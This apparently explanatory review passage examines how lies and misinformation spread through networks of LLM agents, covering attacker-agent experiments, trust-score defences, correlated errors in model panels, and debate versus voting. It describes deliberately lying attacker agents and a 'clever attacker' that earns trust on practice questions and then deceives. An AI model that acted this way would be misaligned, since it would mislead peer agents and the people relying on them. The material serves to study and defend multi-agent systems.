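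The prompts probably improved the fit too, because agents that follow them will look as though they are averaging. The researchers told highly agreeable agents to shift their beliefs by 70 to 80 per cent when a peer gave reasons, and moderately agreeable ones by 30 to 40 per cent when a peer exposed a real gap in their reasoning.

Abedini and colleagues took the questions that every honest agent ended up answering correctly without an attacker, then counted how many honest agents started with the right answer but finished with a wrong one when an attacker joined. In groups of six, 65 per cent of them did so when the attacker was the hub of a star, 33 per cent in a complete graph, and 24 per cent when the attacker was on the edge of a star. The model predicts the same order. It also predicts that adding honest agents dilutes an attacker's influence in a complete graph but helps much less against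 a hub, because each outer agent still hears only the hub. In the experiments, attacks generally became less successful when groups grew from four to eight agents, and the improvement was smallest when the attacker was the hub.

Under the model, agents more open to influence should end up closer to the attacker. They nearly always did in stars with the attacker at the hub, but not in complete graphs. There, highly agreeable GPT-5 mini agents gave in only 2.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 15.5 per cent for moderately agreeable ones. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 4.5 and 13.8 per cent. Each agent in a complete graph could see that the attacker was outnumbered, so the agreeable agents may have followed the majority, which is closer to voting than to averaging.

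### Lowering the attacker's weight

The worked case suggests three defences, which are to add honest agents, make them less open, or give the liar less weight. Adding agents costs money. Making them less open means that they learn less from one another, and a stubborn but mistaken honest agent then gains influence. Abedini and colleagues therefore concentrated on the weights. If honest agents give the liar a weight of $w$ and share the rest among themselves, they settle at

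$$x=\frac{Lw}{1-L(1-w)}$$

With $L$ at 0.8, the final opinion is 0.04 when $w$ is 0.01, 0.29 when $w$ is 0.1, and 0.67 when $w$ is 0.5.

In the experiment, a central owner scored every agent on questions with known answers and attached the score to each of its messages. The honest agents had instructions to follow the most trusted agents, even against a majority. In the "warm-up" version, the owner set each agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy on ten practice questions (80 per cent accuracy gave 0.64) and then froze the scores. In the "sparse" version, every agent started at 0.5, and the owner updated the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. A third version combined the two. The researchers also tested an attacker that answered the practice questions correctly and began lying afterwards.

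The table shows the share of honest agents that gave in, averaged over the three attacker positions.

| | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Sparse | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Warm-up, clever attacker | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Combined, clever attacker | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

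The defence worked well against the ordinary attacker, except that the sparse version made MiniMax-M2.5 agents perform slightly worse. Against the clever attacker, all five models did much worse with frozen scores than with no defence, because the honest agents were told to follow whoever had the highest score, and the attacker had earned that score. Continuing to update the scores reversed most of the loss, but three of the five models still did worse than they had against an ordinary attacker with no defence.

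The defence also needs a trusted owner and a supply of questions with known answers, which an open network of agents from different companies may lack. Because the owner scores only the answer each agent gives before the discussion, a liar could answer correctly, keep its score, and switch to the false answer once the discussion began. The researchers note that attackers might also lie only about the few decisions that matter to them. These are problems for any system that computes trust from past conduct.

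### A pull that comes from the model itself

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about stubbornness. They had groups of 30 agents, running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, discuss climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each agent started at one of five positions, from strong opposition to strong support. A separate program converted each post into a number between −1 and 1, and the researchers compared how well different models of opinion change predicted the opinions in new discussions.

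Adding each agent's attachment to its starting opinion barely improved on DeGroot's model, and the fitted weight of this attachment never exceeded 0.04. Adding a constant pull on all the agents towards one opinion reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. This pull had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, and the opinion it favoured varied with the language model and the topic. Agents running Llama 3.1 gave their neighbours a weight of less than 0.04 on every topic.

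In the equations, such a pull is the same as adding one more stubborn agent that everybody hears. It could protect a group from a liar if the language model's built-in view is right, or entrench an error if that view is wrong. Probine and colleagues suggest that training may have given the models a consistent stance on health misinformation, which would explain why the pull usually mattered most for vaccines. They also warn that the pull may partly reflect their prompts or the program that scored the posts.

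The two sets of results may be compatible. In the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, each honest agent produced its own starting answer, so attachment to that answer would look the same as a pull towards the language model's built-in view. Probine and colleagues assigned the starting positions, which let them tell the two effects apart. The stubbornness that Abedini and colleagues measured may therefore come largely from the model's built-in view.

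### Where averaging differs from weighing evidence

Suppose two agents start with no preference between north and south, and each finds independent evidence that makes it 70 per cent sure of north. The combined evidence makes north about 84 per cent likely ($0.49/(0.49+0.09)$). Averaging their opinions leaves both agents at 70 per cent, because an average can't exceed the highest opinion. An answer of 70 per cent would be correct only if both had found the same evidence.

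Multiplying the odds fixes this problem but can make agents count the same evidence more than once. If the two agents, now both at 84 per cent, exchange opinions again and treat them as new evidence, they reach 97 per cent without having learned anything. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) studies agents that combine beliefs this way. A central agent influences the group as much as several duplicate agents would, because its evidence reaches the others by many routes and they count it each time.

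Weighing evidence is sometimes much like averaging. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a single step of one kind of Bayesian updating has exactly the Friedkin-Johnsen form, in which the agent moves partly towards the new message and partly back to its starting belief. The trouble comes when the agent gives the message the same weight each time it returns. A careful reasoner would ask where the message came from and, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, would discount a sender that is likely to be misleading.

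Averaging also leaves out the order in which agents speak, because everyone updates at once. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies agents that act one after another and take earlier choices at face value. Early agents then have too much influence, as in a cascade, and the group can end up wrong or divided. Adding links can change the group's chance of being right, although it makes no difference to averaging in large networks.

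The most serious limitation of averaging is that it treats a liar and a well-informed agent the same way. Suppose ten agents believe the northern division took in 84 million, while the checker has opened the spreadsheet and insists that the figure is 50 million. If the ten have an openness of 0.8, they move only 29 per cent of the way to the correct figure, as far as they would have moved towards a lie. Agents that weigh evidence could look at the cell and accept the correction at once. Discarding extreme values before averaging would limit a lone liar's influence, but here it would discard the checker's correct figure.

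## What experiments show about network shape

The epidemic and averaging models both predict that a false claim does the most harm when it starts at a hub. The effect of adding links is less clear, because extra links help an epidemic grow but can also let each agent hear more honest peers, which dilutes a liar's influence. Researchers can test this by giving the same agents the same questions and changing who hears whom.

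### One attacker in five networks

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) reports an early test of this kind. Each team had six agents running GPT-4o-mini, one of which was an attacker. In the first of ten turns, every agent answered a question alone and gave its reasons. In each later turn, each agent read its neighbours' latest answers and reasons, reviewed its own, and answered again. The attacker gave a wrong answer and invented reasons for it.

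The table shows the average accuracy of the honest agents on 153 true-or-false statements of fact. In the runs with one attacker, the attacker was at the end of the chain, the top of the tree or the centre of the star.

| Network | Links | Before discussion | After, no attacker | After, one attacker | After, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 93.5% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Binary tree | 5 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
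| Ring | 6 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Star | 10 | 95.0% | 92.9% | 66.8% | 57.0% |
| Complete graph | 15 | 94.1% | 93.5% | 80.4% | 58.5% |

With one attacker, accuracy in the star network fell by 28.2 percentage points, or 29.7 per cent of its starting value. Discussion did little harm when all the agents were honest, so the attacker caused almost all of the drop.

A plain star of six agents has only five links. The paper's measurements for its star match a hub surrounded by a ring, in which each outer agent also talks to two others. The result therefore doesn't describe a star whose outer agents can hear only the hub.

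*NetSafe* concludes that less connected networks are safer. But the complete graph, which has the most links, was the second safest with one attacker, although its spectral radius would have ranked it as the most vulnerable. One possible reason is that each honest agent in the complete graph hears four honest peers besides the attacker, while an outer agent in this star hears only two. The advantage disappeared with two attackers.

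The researchers also asked whether the drawing of a network is enough to predict the damage. They calculated three static measures, so called because they don't require running the agents:

- Network efficiency is the average, over all pairs of agents, of 1 divided by the number of steps between them.
- Attack path vulnerability is the share of shortest routes that start at the attacker or pass through it.
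- Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if its neighbours also have high scores. Here it measures how central the attacker is.

The paper compared each measure with final accuracy using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over three sets of questions, tau was 0.37 for attack path vulnerability, 0.07 for efficiency and −0.57 for centrality. The paper treats only attack path vulnerability as a useful predictor.

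This seems to be a sign error. Accuracy should fall as the attacker becomes more central, so a negative tau means that centrality predicted accuracy as expected. Its tau was −0.90 on both factual and commonsense questions, which is close to a perfect prediction. The paper reports a tau of 0.70 for attack path vulnerability on the factual statements, but its published numbers yield −0.70, so it appears to have reversed the sign for that measure alone. Centrality was therefore the best predictor of the three, although it failed on maths problems and five networks are too few to establish a rule.

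Centrality was also a poor predictor in a more direct test. Moving the attacker from the hub of the *NetSafe* star to its edge raised final accuracy on commonsense questions only from 53.5 to 55.5 per cent. Abedini and colleagues found a much larger difference between these two positions. The *NetSafe* star also links its outer agents in a ring, which may explain the smaller difference, because an attacker at the edge can reach two other outer agents without going through the hub.

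The language model and the type of question could matter more than the network's shape. With agents running on Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy on the factual statements fell from 78 to 29 per cent in the chain and from 76 to 9 per cent in the star. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent, so most agents had adopted the attacker's answers. On the maths problems, GPT-4o-mini agents ended with 83 to 86 per cent accuracy in all five networks.

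When the attacker promoted stereotypes, the honest agents almost never agreed, and they sometimes corrected the attacker. Its accuracy rose from 4.7 to 22.8 per cent in the complete graph, where the dense links that spread its false claims also let corrections reach it. In the tree, its accuracy never exceeded 10.9 per cent.

*NetSafe* also claims that larger teams are more vulnerable, but in the star, both larger teams were more accurate than the original one, which had five honest agents. Accuracy rose from 66.8 per cent with five honest agents to 74.9 per cent with seven, then fell to 71.1 per cent with nine.

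### Errors and insights use the same links

Tests with an attacker mainly measure the harm that links do. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also measured the benefit in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave six GPT-3.5 agents, each with its own role, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Messages went only from earlier agents to later ones. They started with a complete graph, in which each agent hears from every earlier agent, and removed links at random until only a chain was left.

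The error test used 500 questions the team had answered correctly. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. The insight test used 500 questions the team had got wrong. This time they gave one agent the correct answer and checked whether the final answer became right.

The effect of an error was up to 19 per cent lower in the chain than in the complete graph. The effect of an insight was 10.5 per cent higher in the complete graph than in the chain. These figures come from an index, averaged over the questions, and not directly from the share of answers that changed. For a team of $N$ agents, the index on one question is

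$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{F_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if changing agent $i$'s output flips the final answer between right and wrong, and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is the agent's degree. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_i}$ gives less weight to well-connected agents, which hides much of the difference between the networks.

In a complete graph of six, every agent has five links, so each flip counts as 0.45. In a chain, a flip counts as 1 for the two end agents and 0.71 for the others, or 0.80 on average. If a flip is equally likely whichever agent the researchers change, the 19 per cent fall in the index means about 55 per cent fewer answers flipped from right to wrong in the chain than in the complete graph. By the same reasoning, a correct insight changed the final answer about twice as often in the complete graph.

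Removing links therefore greatly reduces both effects. A chain works well for a team that is usually right and has one member who makes a mistake, but much less well when most of the team is wrong and one member knows the answer.

Shen and colleagues found that overall accuracy was highest at moderate sparsity, between the complete graph and the chain. They recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones. To do this, a designer has to know which agents are likely to be right about a given question. Their system, EIB-Learner, tries to predict this from the question and the agents' roles. It uses one neural network to simulate how errors spread through a sparse graph and another to simulate how insights spread through a dense one, then combines the results into a new network of agents.

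Two existing methods for choosing links, AgentDropout and AgentPrune, were no better than moderately sparse random graphs at balancing the spread of errors against the spread of insights. Some of the benefit of such methods may therefore come from having fewer links rather than from choosing the right ones.

### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

Agents in working systems also have different jobs, which affect whether they notice an error. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared six existing systems, of which two were linear, two flat and two hierarchical. In a linear system, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat system, all the agents talk to one another. In a hierarchical system, some agents talk to one another and a higher-level agent evaluates their work.

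The systems had two to five agents running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and one agent in each was faulty. The researchers either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones. They measured the quality of the final result on programming, maths, translation and text evaluation.

Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in the linear systems, 10.5 per cent in the flat ones and 5.5 per cent in the hierarchical ones. The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which can compare several agents' attempts at the same work. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a third judges. Planted errors sometimes improved this system's results, by up to 12.1 per cent when it evaluated texts using GPT-3.5.

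Huang and colleagues always put the fault in a debater or a problem-solver, never in the judge or critic that gave the final answer. Their experiment shows that a sound judge can protect a team from a faulty worker. It doesn't test what happens when the judge is faulty, so it doesn't necessarily contradict *NetSafe*, where the network with a central agent did worst.

The systems also differ in their tasks and number of agents. One linear and one flat system did only programming, where faults reduced performance by 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for translation. Another flat system, Camel, has just two agents. With two agents and a two-way link, a chain, a star and a complete graph are all the same network, so Camel's result can't be due to its network being flat.

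Huang and colleagues encouraged agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the performance lost in two of the weaker systems, one linear and one flat.

Hierarchies did very badly in a more recent experiment. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents without altering the agents themselves. They did this in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks and three model configurations. Under these faults, a flat workflow completed 53.0 per cent of its tasks, a sequential one 3.3 per cent and a hierarchical one 3.2 per cent.

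Most of the flat workflow's advantage arose when an agent passed its results or evidence to the agent that would check them or make a decision. If this message never arrived, the flat workflow's success rate was about 67 percentage points higher than the others'. If the message was corrupted, the gap was about 42 points. When the fault affected an earlier request or observation, the gap was less than 0.7 points.

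The flat workflow did better because the evidence could often reach the deciding agent by a second route. Among runs that failed, switching to the flat workflow fixed 19.3 to 27.0 per cent, while switching models fixed only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Even a very capable model can't use evidence it never receives. A second route doesn't help if the same fault affects both routes.

The two sets of results are consistent. The judges studied by Huang and colleagues saw more than one attempt at the work, and in the flat workflow studied by Zhou and colleagues, the deciding agent had another way to get the evidence. In both cases the team did well because its decision didn't depend on a single message. Only some hierarchies have this property, so whether a team is hierarchical is a poor guide to how well it will resist errors.

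### Networks that agents build themselves

In these experiments, the researchers or the system's designers fixed the network. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let the agents form their own networks. Each network began with four unconnected agents and grew over 100 steps. At each step, some agents wrote messages to persuade others to work with them. The recipients decided how much text, how many rounds of discussion and how much reasoning effort to devote to each sender.

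The networks developed hubs through preferential attachment, in which agents with many connections attract more. The experiment's design made this more likely, because the software that chose which agents met favoured types that already communicated more. The agents then decided how strong each new connection would be.

When the agents differed only in their language model, those running the stronger model usually became more central, but an agent's role could matter more than its model. "Explainers" became more central than "verifiers" even when the verifiers ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and the explainers on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of senior jobs. This arrangement is bad for stopping false claims, because a careful checker does the most good when it is central.

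The researchers then froze the networks and had the agents discuss 50 questions for five rounds each. They report that false claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while false claims from peripheral agents often spread no further. True evidence also spread better when it came from central agents.

The evidence for this difference is limited. The published graphs compare networks where reliable agents became central with networks where unreliable ones did, but they don't compare central and peripheral sources in the same network. All the agents in this test ran on the same model, and it is unclear what made some of them more reliable.

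A final test reduced how much the explainers could communicate to the verifiers. This made answers slightly more truthful when the explainers were less reliable than the verifiers, and less truthful when they were more reliable. Weakening a hub therefore helps only if the hub is worse informed than the agents it influences.

### When a hub protects the group

A hub can check every claim that passes through it, but it can also contaminate everyone who listens to it. Suppose that the outer agents in a star believe whatever the hub tells them. A false claim starts at the hub with probability $h$ and at an outer agent otherwise. The hub catches an outer agent's false claim with probability $v$, but nobody checks the hub. The chance that the claim reaches the whole group is then

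$$h+(1-h)(1-v)=1-v(1-h)$$

If each of ten agents is equally likely to make the error, the probability $h$ that it starts at the hub is 0.1. A hub that catches 90 per cent of the false claims it receives from other agents then lets 19 per cent of all false claims reach the whole group, while a hub that never checks lets all of them through. An attacker who can choose where to plant a claim will plant it at the hub, which makes $h$ equal to 1. The claim then always reaches the whole group, however well the hub checks what other agents send it.

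The main experiments fit this pattern. Huang and colleagues tested faulty workers under a sound judge, which corresponds to $h=0$ with a hub that checks. The attacker was the hub in the *NetSafe* star and in the worst case that Abedini and colleagues tested. Xie and colleagues tested both positions and found that the false claim spread much further from the manager at the hub than from a worker.

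A hub that checks claims can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true one. If the checker in the team of five could reach the others only through a manager, and the manager dismissed the corrected revenue figure, nobody else would hear it. Giving the outer agents a second hub may reduce both risks. In *NetSafe*, a star with two centres finished at 81.2 per cent accuracy on the factual statements, against 66.8 per cent for a star with one.

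### Comparing networks fairly

Most of these experiments changed the number of messages along with the shape of the network. In *NetSafe*, each round of discussion involved 30 messages on the complete graph, 12 on the ring and 10 on the chain. Shen and colleagues also reduced the number of messages whenever they removed a link. An agent with more neighbours has more to read and may pay less attention to each message, so the amount of text may partly explain a difference between two networks. Huang and colleagues compared systems that each had their own roles and ways of conversing, and did not try to equalise the number of messages.

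A few comparisons held the number of messages fixed. The chain and the tree in *NetSafe* each have five links, but with one attacker the chain finished at 84.2 per cent and the tree at 75.0 per cent. The attacker had one neighbour in the chain and two in the tree, so its position may explain the gap. Abedini and colleagues moved the attacker within a single network, which also keeps the number of messages the same. Zhang and Krishnamurthy fixed the total amount of communication that each growth step added, but not the number of links.

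The simplest fair test would compare networks with equal numbers of agents and links. With six agents, a chain, a tree and a plain star all have five links. Researchers would use the same model, instructions, questions, number of rounds and rule for choosing the final answer for every network. They would also limit how much text each agent reads, since the hub of a star receives five messages per round and an outer agent only one.

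Comparing a ring with a complete graph is harder because they use different numbers of messages per round. With six agents, five rounds in a ring use 60 messages, as do two rounds in a complete graph. But the extra rounds give a false claim more time to spread and agents more chances to correct it. Researchers could compare the networks once with equal rounds and once with equal messages to see whether the ranking changes.

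The effect of a fault also depends on where it is in the network, so researchers should put it at each position in turn and report both the average and the worst result. The average is a reasonable guide to accidental errors if every agent is equally likely to make one, while the worst result shows what an attacker who knows the network could do. Researchers also need runs without a fault, to separate the harm it causes from the ordinary effects of discussion. Finally, they need runs in which only one agent has the correct answer, because otherwise a network whose agents ignore one another would look safest.

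## When more sources and votes correct an error

Asking several agents the same question helps only to the extent that they don't all make the same mistake, just as a second route for a message helps only if the same fault doesn't affect both routes.

The classic result on voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that $n$ agents (an odd number) choose between two answers, that each is right with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

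$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below it. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) connects the theorem to machine learning, where engineers build accurate systems by combining many weak ones.

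If three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.8^3$, or 51.2 per cent. Exactly two are right with probability $3\times0.8^2\times0.2$, or 38.4 per cent. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time.

### Votes that share an error

According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), theorists often relax the independence assumption by adding an opinion leader who sways the voters. A simpler version has no leader. With probability $c$, all the agents share one draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise they answer independently. The majority is then right with probability

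$$c\,p+(1-c)\,P_n$$

Since $P_n$ can't exceed 1, adding agents can't raise this above $1-c(1-p)$. The table shows the majority's accuracy when each agent is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Agents | Independent ($c=0$) | $c=0.2$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 87.7% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 96.0% | 90.0% |

Sharing also makes unanimity less informative. Three agents that all agree are right 98.5 per cent of the time if they are independent, but only 86.3 per cent if $c$ is 0.5.

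In this model, $c$ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. Statisticians use that correlation, usually written $\bar\rho$ when averaged over all pairs, to express a group's size in independent votes. The average of $n$ correlated errors varies as much as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

With a correlation $c$ of 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 votes, and even a very large group is worth only 2. The measure describes how much correlation reduces the group's information, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. At this correlation, the majority of a large group is still right ten percentage points more often than a single agent.

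### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on many right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

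Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Using models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

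More recent studies measure panels of models that judge other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Five of the judges were already worth 1.96. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

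Kohli emphasises that the panel barely beat its best judge, which scored 71.8 per cent. But identifying that judge requires scoring all nine against known answers. The average judge scored about 67.5 per cent, so the vote gained about four and a half points over a judge picked at random.

Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their three votes were worth 1.41 independent ones, and the majority's accuracy was 93.3 per cent. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open models increased the panel's value to 3.83 independent votes but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5 per cent. On a second dataset, where the leading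 models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate. Weaker models can thus make a panel's votes more independent while also adding errors, and only a test on questions with known answers shows which effect is larger.

Voting helps less when the voters are versions of the same model. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The 21 judges together were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed every individual judge. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one model identified the speakers at council meetings with accuracies of 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 per cent. Their majority vote was 87.7 per cent accurate, compared with the 94.3 per cent expected if their errors had been independent.

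Some of this apparent agreement on errors comes from bad tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions on which all 37 models in its sample were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and the paper traces some of this agreement to flaws in the test. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed with one another, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. These measurements may therefore overstate the correlation somewhat.

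### Ten reports from one origin

Copied reports are the extreme case of a shared error. Suppose again that a source is right 80 per cent of the time and that both answers are initially equally likely. One report of "north" makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of north. Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 4, so ten independent reports in total give odds of about a million to one. But if the other nine are copies of the first, they would say "north" whether or not it was right, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

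In the team of five, the checker's approval is good evidence that 84 is 75 per cent more than 48, but it is no evidence that the spreadsheet gives the 2025 revenue as 84 million.

Reports from one source can also be partly independent, as when three agents each read the same blurry scan. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how many independent reports such a group is worth. In its puzzles, two sources each produced three reports, and every report was right 65 per cent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.70 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation was 0.6, and 1 if the reports were exact copies.

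A common remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this by comparing models' probability estimates with the exact answer, which a program can compute for these puzzles. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their estimates got worse because they discarded good evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when reports were independent and better by about the same amount when they were copies. A blanket rule against double counting can therefore make a careful model less accurate.

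### Misinformation without a liar

The studies of correlated errors do not show what happens when some members of a group have read something false and then talk to the others. Becker and colleagues designed their experiments to test this. They took 1,142 questions on commonsense, moral judgment and facts that require several steps to find. For each question, Llama-3.3 wrote a false statement that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and conspiracy theory. The resulting collection, MINT, contains 10,278 passages.

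A single agent that read a plain false statement about its question lost 12 to 43 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model and the task. The statement's style made little difference. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, so the larger losses came from the false content, not from the extra text.

The group experiments used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading. These passages were much more harmful than the rest. On moral questions, they lowered single agents' scores by 57 to 81 points, compared with 14 to 27 for the unconfirmed passages. The group results therefore apply to unusually effective misinformation.

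Three copies of a model then debated each question, after none, one, two or all three had read the passage. To isolate the effect of debate, Becker and colleagues compared it with a vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the same number exposed to the passage. Without this comparison, a group that only outvoted its one misinformed member would seem to have corrected the error through debate.

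The table shows the debate's accuracy minus the vote's, in percentage points. The debates also ended in a vote. Differences of a few points are often within the margin of error.

| Task | Model | One of three misinformed | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Llama-3.3 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| | GPT-OSS | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| Moral judgment | Llama-3.3 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
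| | GLM-4.7 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| | GPT-OSS | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| Commonsense | Llama-3.3 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| | GPT-OSS | −6 | +12 | +10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was worse for all three models. Two honest agents that vote separately can outvote the third, but in a debate it can persuade them. With a misinformed majority, debate usually did better, by up to 24 points, or up to 29 when the last speaker's answer replaced the vote. Even so, groups in which every agent had read the passage ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't.

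Debate helps even when all three agents have read the same falsehood, because the passages didn't fool every reader. In debates with one misinformed agent, that agent began with the intended wrong answer only 30 to 64 per cent of the time, so a group whose members have all read the falsehood often includes an agent that still has the right answer.

Part of the gain may come from differences in setup rather than the agents' influence on one another. A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, while the three separate answers used at most 4,800, so debating agents had more opportunity to reconsider. The passage was also placed in the description of the agent's role for debates but next to the question for separate answers, which could change how much the model attended to it.

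### Frequent dissent and the last word

The misinformed agent won over more of its peers mainly because it disagreed with them more often. It disagreed with a given peer 50 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 7 to 39 per cent for an uninformed agent. However, it was less persuasive than an uninformed agent in any single disagreement. On moral questions, an uninformed agent that disagreed with the misinformed agent in the first turn had adopted its answer by the second in 20 to 25 per cent of cases. It adopted the answer of a dissenting uninformed peer in 48 to 50 per cent of cases, partly because that peer was usually right.

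Suppose a misinformed agent disagrees with a peer in 80 per cent of debates and persuades the peer in a quarter of those disagreements. It then converts the peer in 20 per cent of all debates. An uninformed agent that disagrees in 20 per cent of debates and persuades the peer in half of those disagreements converts the peer in 10 per cent of all debates.

Speaking order also had a large effect. The agents spoke in the same order every turn, and each saw the current draft answer. The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 0 to 17 per cent of cases when it spoke first and in 24 to 62 per cent when it spoke last. The last speaker's answer is probably the draft that the others see at the start of the next turn. In an earlier set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last, and with two of the three models it looked far more persuasive than its peers on factual questions.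 This advantage disappeared once the researchers varied its position. Varying the speaking order is therefore a simple way to reduce this effect.

It also helped to add one sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information might be unreliable and should be checked against the task and the agent's own knowledge. When all three agents were misinformed, this warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the group voted and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. With one misinformed agent, the warning did not always help, but where it did, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

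The warning had a much larger effect than Yu and colleagues' reminder to think independently. Perhaps this is because a model may already have learned the answer to a trivia question but has nothing to check a claim about an invented product against. Timing also mattered in Becker and colleagues' experiments, where an extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the final vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the other agents had already settled on their answers.

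### When discussion beats a vote

Without planted misinformation, discussion adds little to voting, and most of the benefit that people attribute to debate comes from having several answers to count. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting using five agents and seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent, a vote without discussion 76.9 per cent, and the best form of debate 73.8 per cent. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 per cent.

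Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion doesn't make agents more accurate on average. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, and each answer it hears adds one to the count for that answer. Suppose an agent has 4 counts for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 80 per cent. It then hears five answers, each of which is right with probability 80 per cent. On average, four are right and one is wrong, which would bring the counts to 8 and 2 and leave the belief at 80 per cent. The belief is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Individual agents may still gain or lose confidence in the right answer.

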